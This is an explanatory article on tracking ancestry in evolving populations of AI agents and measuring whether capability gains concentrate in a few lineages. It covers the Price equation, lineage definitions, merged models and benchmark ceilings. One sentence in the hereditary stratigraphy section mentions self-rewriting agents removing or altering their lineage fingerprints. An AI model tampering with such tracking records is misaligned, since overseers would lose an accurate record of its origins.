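# Measuring whether capability gains concentrate in a few lineages of an evolving agent population

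## What it means for gains to go to a few lineages

An evolving agent population is a set of AI agents that changes as some process copies certain agents, alters the copies and discards other agents. Each agent is usually a large language model plus the instructions, tools and code that direct its work. Researchers run such populations to produce better agents. A market could produce a similar population without anyone planning it, if firms keep copying the agents that earn money and drop the ones that don't.

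Suppose a population has ten agents and its average score on a test rises from 42 to 60. This could happen because all ten lines of descent improved by 18 points. It could also happen without any agent improving, if nine of the original agents scored 40, the tenth scored 60, and exact copies of the tenth replaced the other nine. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which agent descends from which and how much each line of descent added to the rise.

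### The evolutionary loop

A population of agents evolves through a repeated cycle of copying an agent, varying the copy, evaluating the agents on some task, and selecting which of them stay and which become parents. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) summarized Darwin's argument in three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. None of these principles depends on genes, but a group of software products that merely exist side by side may not meet them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) therefore derives results about competition between lines of language models only under explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection.

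Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a very simple version of the loop in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their twenty agents all run on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each task is to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for each answer. In the "accuracy" version of the market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the "token" version, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays one unit for every token (a word or fragment of a word) it writes.

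An agent whose balance drops below zero goes bankrupt and leaves. To replace it, the experimenters pick one of the five most profitable survivors at random and have Claude write a variation of that agent's prompt for a new agent. This continues for 25 rounds. The agents never learn the payment rules or how well they are doing.

The rules still have a strong effect. At the start of the token version, an average answer took 309 tokens, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and went broke in the fifth round. An agent that answered in under 100 tokens could survive indefinitely, so prompts that told the model to be a silent calculator or to show no steps spread. The model multiplies large numbers badly when it doesn't write out its working, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, averaged over ten runs, although no rule in that market penalised accuracy. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy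 rose from 37% to 94%.

### Lineages, drift and takeover

The *population* is the set of agents alive, or eligible for copying, at a given time. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that modify their own software, uses the term more broadly. It counts every variant ever evaluated as part of the population and calls the variants that may become parents the "archive". Under the definition used here, only the archive is the population.

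A *founder* is an agent present when tracking begins, and a *lineage* is a founder together with all its descendants. How agents are grouped into lineages therefore depends on when tracking begins. The twenty founders in the arithmetic market were rewrites of one original prompt, so if tracking had begun one step earlier, every agent in every round would have belonged to a single lineage.

Biologists also define "lineage" in more than one way. *Q&A*, a primer on genetic lineages by Masel, Smith and colleagues, defines a lineage as all the copies of a DNA position that descend from one founding mutation. Later mutations start sublineages within it. *Interpreting the Tape of Life*, by Dolson, Lalejini and colleagues, uses the word more narrowly for the unbroken chain of parents and offspring that leads to one individual, and calls the history of the whole population its phylogeny.

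*Selection* changes the make-up of a population because agents with certain traits survive or reproduce more than others. *Drift* is change in lineage shares caused by chance in which agents become parents, not by differences in merit. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether these are separate processes. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* describes one camp that treats drift as "indiscriminate sampling" and selection as "discriminate sampling", and another that sees them as two aspects of a single process. The definition of drift has also become controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*. The practical problem is smaller in software, because the experimenter writes the copying rule and can deliberately make it ignore merit.

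Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third, "neutral" version of their experiment without money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and randomly chosen parents supplied the replacements. After 25 rounds, only 6.7 of the 20 founders, on average, still had descendants, and the largest lineage held 32% of the population, up from 5% at the start. That lineage grew by chance, but someone who saw only the final shares might well have taken it for the best one.

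Lineages were much more concentrated in the token market, where an average of 1.3 founders had living descendants at the end and the leading lineage held 93% of the agents. Turnover was almost the same as in the neutral version (1.99 agents a round against two), so it cannot explain the gap. In the accuracy market, the effect of selection is probably larger than the raw comparison suggests. Its figures, 5.1 surviving founders and a leading share of 47%, are fairly close to the neutral ones, but far fewer agents went bankrupt there. The counts of agents in each version imply about 19 replacements per run, against 48 in the neutral version, so drift had less than half as many chances to eliminate a lineage.

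*Takeover* is the point at which every living agent descends from one founder. It happened in eight of the ten token runs and in none of the neutral ones. Takeover alone is weak evidence of merit, however, because in a finite population with blind copying, one founder's descendants will eventually take over if the loop runs for long enough. Similarly, Masel and colleagues note that most mutations die out through drift, some take over, and selection can help or hinder either outcome. Selection changes how soon takeover happens. Dolson and colleagues expect the ancestry of any population to collapse periodically onto a single path unless some ecological force keeps different kinds of individual coexisting, and they expect strong selection to make this happen sooner.

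### Descendants, capability and gains

With a record of ancestry, an observer can measure three different things. *Lineage share* is the fraction of the current population that belongs to a lineage. *Capability* is current measured performance on a stated set of tasks. *Gain share* is the fraction of the population's total improvement over a period that an observer credits to a lineage. The three are easy to confuse because they often move together, since selection for capable agents gives those agents more descendants.

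A made-up example shows how they differ. Ten agents belong to three lineages, and each agent attempts the same 100 tasks at the start and end of a period. The number of agents in each lineage stays the same throughout.

| Lineage | Agents | Lineage share | Tasks solved per agent, start | Tasks solved per agent, end | Gain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 50 | 51 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 20% | 80 | 80 | 0% |
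| C | 2 | 20% | 20 | 47 | 90% |

The population average rises from 50 to 56, which amounts to 60 extra tasks across the ten agents. A's six agents contribute 6 of these and C's two agents contribute 54. So A has the most descendants and B has the best agents, but C made nearly all the progress and is still the weakest. A developer who looked for the source of the improvement among the top scorers would study B, which did not improve.

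The arithmetic is this simple only because each lineage stayed the same size. In the opening example, copies of one agent scoring 60 replaced nine agents scoring 40. That lineage raised the average by 18 points, yet none of its members was better than its founder. It gets credit for the whole gain if "gain" means a better population, but for none of it if "gain" means better agents, so anyone measuring the gain has to choose one definition.

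A lineage can leave many descendants without being capable. In the token version of the arithmetic market, the lineage that won nearly all the places was bad at arithmetic. Where takeover occurred, the winning lineage made up the population, so its accuracy was the population's accuracy. The market selected for profit, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure. A large lineage share is therefore evidence of a capability only to the extent that selection acts on that capability.

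In the accuracy version, about 6% of final-round answers were wrong. Even if agents outside the leading lineages, 53% of the total, had given all of those wrong answers, they would still have been right about 89% of the time. High final accuracy was therefore not confined to one lineage in each run. However, the lineage figures that Pilgrim and colleagues report count agents rather than correct answers, so they don't show whether several lineages improved. Some founders may have received good prompts in the initial shuffle and then outlived the others, in which case much of the rise in accuracy from 37% to 94% came from replacement. Testing this would require comparing each surviving founder's initial accuracy with that of its descendants.

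Present capability, the middle quantity, is complicated in two further ways. First, it may be spread across several agents. In one run of an earlier method called Group-Evolving Agents, Yan and colleagues found that the variants together solved nine more of 60 coding tasks than the best individual did. Second, an agent's own score is not a reliable guide to what its descendants will achieve. Masel and colleagues give the example of genes that alter the mutation rate, which affect an individual's offspring without directly affecting its own success. Similarly, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding system, estimates an agent's promise from its descendants' performance as well as its own.

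### Why anyone measures this, and with what

Concentration matters for two reasons. First, a population average can hide which agents improved. A team that sees the average climb may conclude that its method makes agents better in general, when the method only found one good founder early and copied it. Second, agents with a common ancestor can share its faults. If a founder's prompt contains a bad instruction, the copies may contain it too, so agreement among twenty related agents is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty unrelated ones. Pilgrim and colleagues found that heredity made the agents within a run so highly correlated that they treated each run as one data point, which left them with ten per condition instead of two hundred.

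The tools come from several older fields. The practice of tracking ancestry in software comes from evolutionary computation, which solves problems by copying, varying and selecting candidate solutions. *Phylotrack* (2024) describes a library for this tracking, which researchers had mostly programmed anew for each system. Measures of diversity come from biology and ecology. Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021) point out in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?* that most work in evolutionary computation had looked only at how many kinds of solution a population contained and how evenly it was spread among them. They tried biologists' measures that take ancestry into account and found that these mostly behaved differently from the usual ones and seemed to predict a run's long-term success better.

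The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, from economics, is the sum of the squared market shares of the firms in an industry. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) applies it to shares of voting power, and it can be applied to lineage shares just as easily.

No established measure seems to be called "capability concentration". The closest is a proposal in *The Multilarity* (Reilly, 2026), an individual's Internet-Draft submitted in July 2026 that has no formal standing in the Internet Engineering Task Force. It defines a "Capability Concentration Ratio", the share of frontier-relevant capability that belongs to the single largest holder, and "Lineage Diversity", the inverse of the sum of squared lineage shares, which is a standard calculation under a new name. But Reilly uses "lineage" more broadly than common descent, to cover the models, training data and controlling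 organisation behind a system. Neither formula separates gains over a period from capability at one moment, or tests whether the result could be due to chance. The phrase "agentic inequality" is even less relevant, because *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) uses it for disparities that arise from unequal access to AI agents and unequal capabilities among those agents, without considering common descent.

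### The steps of a measurement

Borrowing from all of these fields, a full measurement goes roughly in this order:

1. Decide which agents count as the population and when tracking begins. Every agent present at that moment is a founder.
2. Log the parent of each new agent, and the time at which each agent leaves.
3. Choose the tasks, and score the agents on them at the start and at the end of the period. Starting scores are easy to forget and impossible to recover later unless the founders still exist in storage.
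4. Count the living agents in each lineage to get the lineage shares.
5. Credit the change in capability to lineages, under a rule that says how to treat lineages that grew, shrank or died out.
6. Condense the lineage shares, and separately the gain shares, into a concentration index, a single number that is high when a few lineages account for most of the total.
7. Work out the neutral baseline, meaning the concentration that drift alone would produce with the same population size and turnover, and compare the observed index with it.
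8. Repeat the whole procedure over independent runs, because agents within a run are relatives and a single takeover could be luck.

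## Recording ancestry and deciding what counts as a lineage

Computing lineage shares requires the population's family tree. Biologists usually have to infer such trees, but the program that copies a software agent can record which agent it copied. Dividing the tree into lineages is harder, especially when agents have several parents.

### What to log at each birth

The *Phylogeny Standard* from ALife Data Standards is a shared file format for ancestry trees in artificial-life research. It requires only an identifier for each entry and a list of the entry's closest ancestors in the file. By convention, users also record when the entry appeared and disappeared, and they can add their own fields.

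These four fields are enough to compute lineage shares but not to explain them. For language-model agents, a useful log also records what the child inherited (the underlying model, prompt, code, tools and any stored memory), what the copying step changed, and the results of every evaluation, including the tasks and the number of attempts. For example, if a developer moves the whole population to a newer model halfway through, every lineage may improve at once, and nobody could tell why without a record of model versions.

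GigaEvo (Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) stores most of this. It uses a language model to rewrite programs that solve mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. Its database keeps each program's identifier, source code, status, scores, ancestry and the output of every processing step. A language model also writes a short explanation of why each change from parent to child raised or lowered the score. These explanations are guesses about causes, but anyone can check them against the stored code and scores.

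The log should also keep branches that have died out. *Phylotrack* deletes these by default to save memory, although users can switch this off. A pruned tree still gives the right lineage shares for the present, because it retains the ancestors of every living agent. But if a run began with twenty founders and only one still has descendants, the pruned tree would look the same as if the run had begun with that one agent. Pruning also removes most of the evidence of how many agents were born and died, which the neutral baseline requires. If the scores of the losing agents are deleted too, nobody can find out whether those agents were worse or just unlucky.

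Saving memory is rarely a good reason to prune the ancestry records of a population of language-model agents. With pruning on, Phylotrack used at most 296 MiB to track 100,000 simple agents over 40 generations, and the arithmetic market had only twenty agents at a time. Full copies of model weights take a lot of space, but a developer can delete a dead agent's weights and keep its log entry.

Phylotrack can also save space by giving a child its parent's identifier when the two match on a chosen feature, such as the prompt. Counting identifiers then undercounts any lineage that spread through exact copies. Calculating lineage shares therefore requires the number of living agents with each identifier.

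All of this assumes that one program receives a report of every birth. When a population runs on many machines, a single failed message can leave large parts of the history disconnected, as *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) points out. *Hereditary stratigraphy*, which *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (2024) explains, avoids this by making each agent carry its own record. In each generation, the copying step adds a random value, or "fingerprint", to the record that the child inherits. To find out how two agents are related, an analyst compares their records from the beginning. The first mismatch proves that their lines had split by then. Matching values suggest shared ancestry but don't prove it, since two separate lines can get the same value by chance. With one-byte fingerprints,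 this happens on average once in 256 comparisons.

The records grow with every generation, so long runs must discard some fingerprints. A "steady" policy keeps them evenly spaced through history, and a "tilted" policy keeps more of the recent ones. Discarding more fingerprints saves space but makes the dates of splits less precise. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) tests this trade-off by rebuilding trees at four resolutions between 1% and 33%. In principle, the technique would suit a market where firms copy one another's agents and nobody keeps a central log. But it would fail if firms, or agents that rewrite their own files, removed or altered the fingerprints.

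### Where to cut the tree

Many runs begin with a single agent, so counting from the start always gives one lineage with a share of 100%. To measure concentration, the analyst has to choose a later point in the run and treat the agents alive then as the founders of separate lineages.

In a small made-up tree, an initial agent R has two children, A and B. A has four children, A1 to A4, and B has one, B1. Each of these five agents has two children, and the ten agents in this third generation are the living population.

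| Where tracking begins | Founders | Lineage shares among the ten living agents |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | R | 100% |
| Generation 1 | A, B | 80%, 20% |
| Generation 2 | A1, A2, A3, A4, B1 | 20% each |

One lineage dominates the population when the cut is at generation 1, but all five lineages are exactly equal when it is at generation 2. Both results are correct, but they describe different periods. A's lineage became larger when A had four children and B had one, and no lineage has gained on any other since.

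As long as each agent has one parent, moving the cut towards the present can split lineages but never join them. Measured concentration therefore stays the same or falls as the cut gets later, until every living agent is its own founder. An analyst can get a low figure by choosing a late cut, so a concentration figure means little without the date of the cut. It's better to report figures for several cuts. To follow concentration over time, the analyst can keep the gap between the cut and the measurement constant, for example at 20 generations.

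Software such as phyloframe can look up an agent's ancestor a set number of steps back or a set time back. The two methods differ when some lineages reproduce faster than others. Ten steps might cover a day in one lineage and a month in another, so choosing founders by steps would compare agents that never lived at the same time. Choosing them by time is usually safer for measuring lineage shares.

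An analyst can also cut at a major innovation. Suppose A3 was the first agent to test its code before submitting it. A3's two children then form a lineage with a 20% share, and the other eight agents form a remainder. This shows how far the innovation spread by descent. But if the analyst picks the innovation after seeing what spread, the lineage will look dominant because of how it was chosen.

The same innovation may also arise twice. The documentation of Phylotrackpy, the Python version of Phylotrack, gives the example of grouping animals by whether they live mostly in water. Fish and whales would count as two separate groups, because the whales' line of descent passes through land animals. If B1 began testing its code independently of A3, B1's descendants should likewise form a second lineage, even though they behave like A3's.

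### Agents with more than one parent

So far every agent has had a single parent, and that is the only case Phylotrack can record, although its developers plan to allow several. Merging language models breaks this assumption. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolve a population of merged models while another language model writes new tasks for them. Their method, AC/DC, starts from at least three "seed" models, all fine-tuned from the same base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives its *task vector*, which represents what fine-tuning changed. To make a child, AC/DC picks two parents at random and takes a weighted average of their task vectors:

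child = base + w × (parent 1 − base) + (1 − w) × (parent 2 − base)

A mutation step then adds some noise to the child's weights.

Dai and colleagues selected eight models from a run that began with three Qwen 2 seeds, choosing a set that together solved as many of the generated tasks as possible. They traced the ancestry of three of these models, from generations 17, 28 and 29, and each descended from all three seeds. Each therefore belongs to three lineages, and the lineages' shares of these three models add up to 300%. Defining lineages from an earlier ancestor doesn't help, because the seeds share a base model and would count as one lineage.

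One solution is to give whole credit for a merged model to its main parent, the one with the larger merge weight. Another is fractional credit, which divides each child among the founders in proportion to the merge weights. A third is to keep the full network of descent without assigning shares. A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose model X takes 60% of its task vector from a code seed and 40% from a maths seed. Its child Y takes 60% from X and 40% from a general-purpose seed.

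| Rule applied to Y | Code seed | Maths seed | General seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole credit to the main parent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fractional credit | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| Network of descent | ancestor | ancestor | ancestor |

Whole credit puts Y in the code lineage, although the general seed contributed more. Errors like this build up with every merge. Whole credit makes more sense when a child is an edited copy of one parent and takes only a snippet from another.

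Fractional credit fits AC/DC better, because without mutation the fractions describe exactly how the seeds' task vectors combine in the child's weights. But the fractions don't measure skills, since a model with 24% of the maths seed's task vector might keep all of that seed's mathematical ability or lose it entirely. A merged model can also solve problems that no seed could. Dai and colleagues show three benchmark questions that at least one merged model answered correctly, while the maths and code experts and eight attempts by the general model all failed. They attribute the success on one of these, a physics question, partly to shorter answers that fit within the test's length limit. AC/DC had selected for short answers, so that advantage came from the evolutionary process and perhaps not from any seed.

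Fractional shares can also hide a loss of diversity. If random merging continues long enough, every model may approach the same blend of the three seeds. Each seed's share would still be about a third, which looks evenly spread, even though the agents would be nearly identical.

The network of descent records all ancestry, but it soon stops distinguishing between agents. A model with 17 generations of two-parent ancestry has 2^17, or 131,072, places in its pedigree, far more than there are models to fill them. In a well-mixed population, nearly every agent will descend from every founder that has any living descendants. The network is most useful for tracing faults, since a bad trait might persist even in agents that inherited little from the founder that had it. It also shows which weak agents were ancestors of successful ones. One generation-14 model in the Qwen 2 run scored 0.476, below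 its parents' 0.528 and 0.488, but it was an ancestor of the selected generation-17 model, so a log that kept only high scorers would have left a gap in that model's ancestry.

Agents can also learn from one another without descent, as when Group-Evolving Agents share experience between branches. In a milder version of this, GigaEvo can prompt a language model to write a new child of a program using analyses of how the program's earlier descendants improved on it. The child can then reuse an older sibling's improvement. The log should record such influences so that a borrowed idea doesn't look like an independent discovery, but in a separate field from parentage, since counting them as descent would link almost every agent to every other.

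### Living populations and archives

Most systems store many more agents than are still eligible to be copied. In GigaEvo, each new program competes for a slot with the program that already holds it. If the new program loses, the system marks it "discarded" but keeps it in the database. AC/DC draws parents from a limited set of active models and regularly saves models to a separate historical archive. The final eight models come from this archive, so they can include models that were no longer eligible to be parents. In the Qwen 2 run, the final eight included one of the original seeds.

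Lineage shares can be very different in an archive and in the living population. In a population of ten that the system replaces in full every generation, lineage A might hold nine places and lineage B one for nine generations, before B's descendants fill all ten places in the tenth. An archive of every agent ever born would then be 81% A and 19% B, although A has no living members. An archive that never deletes anything also keeps all its founders, so it can never show a takeover in a run with several founders.

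Counting the agents in the archive makes sense only if they can still become parents, as they can in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. Even then, many old agents may have almost no chance of being selected. Weighting each agent by its probability of becoming the next parent corrects for this. The sum of the weights in a lineage is then the probability that the next agent will come from that lineage.

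### Inferring ancestry when there is no log

Most publicly available models have no complete record of their ancestry. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to recover the relationships between models from their behaviour. They give each model the same 600 prompts, 100 from each of six benchmarks, and a second model converts each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning. Wu and colleagues join each model's answer vectors into one long vector and compress it with a random projection to 128 numbers, which they call the model's DNA. The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their DNA vectors.

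Wu and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of models, there is a short vector for each model such that

c₁ × D ≤ d ≤ c₂ × D

where D is the difference in behaviour between two models, d is the distance between their vectors, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. So models that behave alike have similar DNA, and the reverse. The proof doesn't mention descent. To make the connection, Wu and colleagues define "evolution" as any change that shifts a model's behaviour by less than a set threshold. By this definition, if B could have evolved from A, then A could equally well have evolved from B. The definition also covers distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs and may inherit none of its weights.

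Wu and colleagues tested the method on 83 related pairs of models from the records of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated. A classifier using the DNA vectors labelled about 92% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 59% for guessing that two models are related whenever they come from the same organisation. Most random pairs will have little in common, which makes them easy to distinguish from related pairs. When Wu and colleagues used only models that split text into tokens in the same way, accuracy fell to between 83% and 87%, depending on which model converted the answers. Agents within one evolving population are often more alike than these models, so their lineages would probably be harder to tell apart.

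Some of the mistakes are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues argue that many of the false positives are real relationships missing from Hugging Face's records. That is plausible for two Qwen models, but their examples also pair a small Qwen-based coding model with Llama 3 and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and they show no line of descent for either pair. Similar training data could make unrelated models behave alike. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two small trees. The first population has five kinds of behaviour but its members are only two steps of ancestry apart on average, while the second has two kinds of behaviour and an average of six steps. An analyst who judged ancestry by behaviour would wrongly conclude that members of the first population are more distantly related.

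To draw a tree, Wu and colleagues use *neighbor-joining*, a standard method from biology. It starts with the distances between all pairs of models, joins two that are close to each other relative to the rest, replaces them with a branching point, and repeats, aiming to make the total branch length as small as possible. The resulting tree has no root, so they place one at the middle of the longest path between any two models. The tree broadly follows the order in which developers released the models between 2023 and 2025, which is some evidence that it reflects their real history.

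However, the midpoint is a good place for the root only if branches changed at similar speeds, and Wu and colleagues conclude from the same tree that the Qwen and Gemma families evolved faster than Llama. DNA distance is also not a reliable clock. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on ten maths examples, its DNA moved by 0.69, compared with 0.80 for 10,000 examples. Some of the 0.69 may be noise, because the models' answers vary from one run to the next.

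Neighbor-joining also places every model at the tip of a branch, even a model that is the direct parent of another, and gives each model a single line of ancestry. At least one of the 305 models has "merge" in its name, and a tree cannot show a merged model's several parents. The tree omits models that nobody kept, so the number of founders and the rate of turnover are unknown. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the prompts could train a copied model to produce different DNA.

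Inferred ancestry is more useful for filling gaps in a partial record. The developers of Vicuna and Orca 2 say they fine-tuned their models from Llama but don't say which version. In Wu and colleagues' map, Vicuna is among the base versions of Llama and Orca 2 is among the chat versions. The DNA was therefore needed only to narrow down which version was the parent.

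## Measuring capability and crediting gains to lineages

Ancestry records show which lineage each agent belongs to. Crediting gains to lineages also requires scores from the start and end of the period and a rule for dividing the difference among the lineages, which some kinds of score don't allow.

### Which scores divide into shares

A count of solved tasks has a meaningful zero, because an agent that scores zero solved nothing. If one agent solves 30 tasks and another solves 10, the stronger agent gave 75% of the correct answers. That share depends on which tasks are in the test. Adding 20 easy tasks that both agents solve would lower it to 62.5%.

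Elo ratings come from chess, and developers also use them to rank language models from head-to-head comparisons. They have no natural zero. The system predicts results from the difference between two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction, but it does change agents' shares of the total. If three agents have ratings of 1,200, 1,000 and 800, the leader holds 40% of the total. Subtracting 700 from each rating raises the leader's share to 56% without any change in the agents.

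Gains in Elo are easier to handle, because subtracting an old rating from a new one cancels any arbitrary constant. But both ratings must be on the same scale. If the agents play only one another and the system keeps their average at 1,000, the average gain is always zero, even if every agent has become much stronger. One solution is to keep a few frozen copies of early agents in the pool with fixed ratings.

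The same problem affects statistical scales that combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, much as item response theory does for exams. In item response theory, only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the predicted score, so the zero point is again arbitrary. Such a scale can therefore show that one lineage is ten points ahead of another, but not that it holds 30% of the population's capability.

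### Ceilings

A test score also has a maximum, which can make the leading lineages look as if they had stopped improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Accuracy stays near zero while the benchmark is too hard, then rises roughly in a straight line, and levels off once the benchmark becomes too easy.

Suppose two lineages of equal size improve by exactly the same amount on the underlying scale, and that the analyst could give them either of two tests:

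| | Easier test, start | Easier test, end | Harder test, start | Harder test, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lineage | 95% | 98% | 50% | 73% |
| Trailing lineage | 50% | 73% | 5% | 12% |

The trailing lineage gets almost 90% of the credit on the easier test, but the leading lineage gets about three-quarters of it on the harder one. A lineage's share of the gains therefore depends partly on which test is used.

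Small gains at the top don't always come from a ceiling. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models while another model rewrote their instructions, stored skills or memories as they worked. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained at most 2.6 points, while Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained 19.3. Here, however, Lin and colleagues consider the strong models' small gains consistent with a ceiling effect.

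A ceiling at 100% would explain little of that gap. On the usual (logistic) S-curve, equal steps in capability multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. The odds rose by about 15% for Opus and about 155% for Qwen3-235B, so a large difference remains after this correction. The real ceiling could be lower, for instance if some of the remaining tasks are faulty, but Opus may also have benefited less. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, started at 3.6% and gained only 4.4 points, though it had plenty of room to improve. On a second benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that this model loaded a stored skill in only 25% of its attempts and usually failed to follow the skills it did load.

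Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when scores have reached a practical ceiling and the top models are statistically indistinguishable. They also built a saturation index from the scores of the top five models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies this index to tests of coding, mathematics, question-answering and writing. In an evolving population, such a check could wrongly flag a test as saturated, because the top five agents may be near-copies of one parent and would then score alike on any test, however hard. It makes more sense to compare the best agents from different lineages. The simplest precaution against saturation is to include many tasks that no agent can solve at the start.

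### Separating replacement from improvement

Once the scores are usable, the analyst can split a change in the population's average into two parts. For each lineage, let q be its share of the population at the start and q′ its share at the end. Let z be the average score of its members at the start and z′ their average at the end. The population average is the sum (written Σ) of share times score over all the lineages, so:

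change in the average = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

Subtracting Σ q′z and adding it back changes nothing, but allows the terms to be regrouped:

change in the average = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′(z′ − z)

The *replacement* part, Σ (q′ − q)z, is the change that would have occurred if lineages had grown and shrunk but kept their old scores. The *improvement* part, Σ q′(z′ − z), is the change in each lineage's score, weighted by its final share and summed over lineages. A lineage that dies out has a final share of zero, so it affects only the replacement part.

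This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in the same way and stresses that q′ is, unusually, the fraction of the later population that descends from a given group of ancestors, whatever those descendants are now like. Similarly, z′ is the score of the descendants. Neither can be calculated without a record of ancestry.

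In a hypothetical population, four lineages each hold a 25% share and score 40, 50, 50 and 60, for an average of 50. In one run, the average rises to 58 because the last lineage grows to 85% and the others shrink to 5% each, with no change in any lineage's score. In another, the average rises to 58 because every lineage gains 8 points, while the shares stay the same.

| | Run with a takeover under way | Run with general progress |
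|---|---|---|
| Final shares | 5%, 5%, 5%, 85% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Final scores | 40, 50, 50, 60 | 48, 58, 58, 68 |
| Final average | 58 | 58 |
| Replacement | +8 | 0 |
| Improvement | 0 | +8 |

In the run where one lineage is taking over, the other three each lose 20 percentage points of share. Their losses lower the average score by 8, 10 and 10 points, while the growing lineage's 60-percentage-point gain in share adds 36, so the average rises by 8 points. Both runs end with the same average, but the best agent still scores 60 in this run, compared with 68 in the other.

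Most real runs will contain both replacement and improvement, and the gain can then be split in more than one way. Suppose the last lineage in the first run also improves from 60 to 64, so the average rises by 11.4 points to 61.4. The formula above weights the 4-point improvement by the lineage's final share of 85%, which gives 8 points of replacement and 3.4 of improvement. Weighting the improvement by the starting share of 25%, and using final scores for the replacement part, gives 10.4 and 1 instead. The 2.4-point difference exists only because the lineage that improved also grew. It's clearest to report the gain as 8 points from replacement, 1 from improvement and 2.4 from their interaction.

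Each lineage's piece of the replacement total also depends on where the score scale has its zero. In the original run, the pieces were −8, −10, −10 and +36. If the analyst instead measures each score from the old average of 50, they become +2, 0, 0 and +6. The total is still 8, but the weakest lineage now gets credit for shrinking. An analyst can avoid this by reporting replacement as one figure for the population and calculating gain shares from the improvement part alone. Each lineage's contribution is then its final share times its change in score.

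### What each part contains

Frank attributes the replacement part to selection, in the broad sense that some ancestors contributed more descendants than others. He shows that it equals the covariance between lineages' scores and their reproductive success, divided by average success. It is positive when higher-scoring lineages leave more descendants per member, whatever the reason. Even in the neutral arithmetic market, a lineage that happened to be accurate could grow by luck and make the replacement part positive. The replacement part should average about zero over many such runs, but one run isn't enough to distinguish selection from drift.

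*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) first applies the same equation to a standard model of biological evolution. If offspring are exact copies and each agent's number of offspring is proportional to its score, the average rises each generation by the variance of the scores divided by their average. In the four-lineage example, the variance and the average are both 50, so the rise is one point. Moving the average by 8 points through replacement would therefore take many generations of such mild selection, or a much harsher selection rule. Harris then models AI systems that design their successors, where a single redesign can change a system drastically. In that model, average reproductive success need not rise without further assumptions, because new designs can be worse than their parents.

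The improvement part includes everything except changes in share. Better prompts count, but so do a newer language model, an easier second test and random variation in scores. Running stored copies of the founders again at the end of the period is one way to check for these other causes. A founder's prompt and code haven't changed, so if its score has gone up, the descendants' gains must be partly due to something other than changes to their prompts and code. The same check shows whether a founder's first score was just lucky.

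The improvement part can also include selection within a lineage. Suppose a founder scores 50 and has two children, which score 40 and 60. Only the better child reproduces, and its descendants are exact copies of it. Applied over the whole period, the equation gives 10 points of improvement. Applied one generation at a time, it gives no improvement from founder to children, since the children average 50, and then 10 points of replacement within the lineage in the next generation.

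Both accounts are right. The lineage produced an agent better than its founder, but the process that altered the copies made as many children worse as it made better. A developer with this result would expect to gain more by testing additional children than by keeping every child. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) gives a version of the Price equation that splits the change into selection between groups, selection within groups, and change during copying. If each lineage is treated as a group, this version distinguishes a lineage that grew from one that replaced its own weak members.

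The equation can also include merged agents, because Frank allows a descendant with several ancestors to count as a fraction of a descendant for each. This matches the fractional credit described earlier for merged models. Agents that arrive from outside are harder to include, because the standard equation gives every later agent an ancestor in the earlier population. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) mentions a generalised form, by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, that can handle newcomers. In the simplest case, the analyst adds a term equal to the newcomers' share of the final population times the difference between their average score and the old population's average. If a developer adds hand-built agents that score 70 to a population that averaged 50, and they make up 10% of the final population, this term is 2 points, which the analyst doesn't credit to the original lineages.

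Some biologists dismiss the Price equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it's only another way of writing the total change, but he thinks separating out selection is useful. The objection matters little for accounting, where the parts should add up by definition. But it does mean we can't use the split to predict whether a lineage responsible for most of this month's improvement will improve again next month.

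### When some lineages get worse

Gain shares can't be read as parts of a whole when a lineage declines, because some can be negative or exceed 100%. Suppose three lineages contribute +12, +2 and −4 points to the population's total. The net gain is 10 points, so their gain shares are 120%, 20% and −40%, which still add up to 100%.

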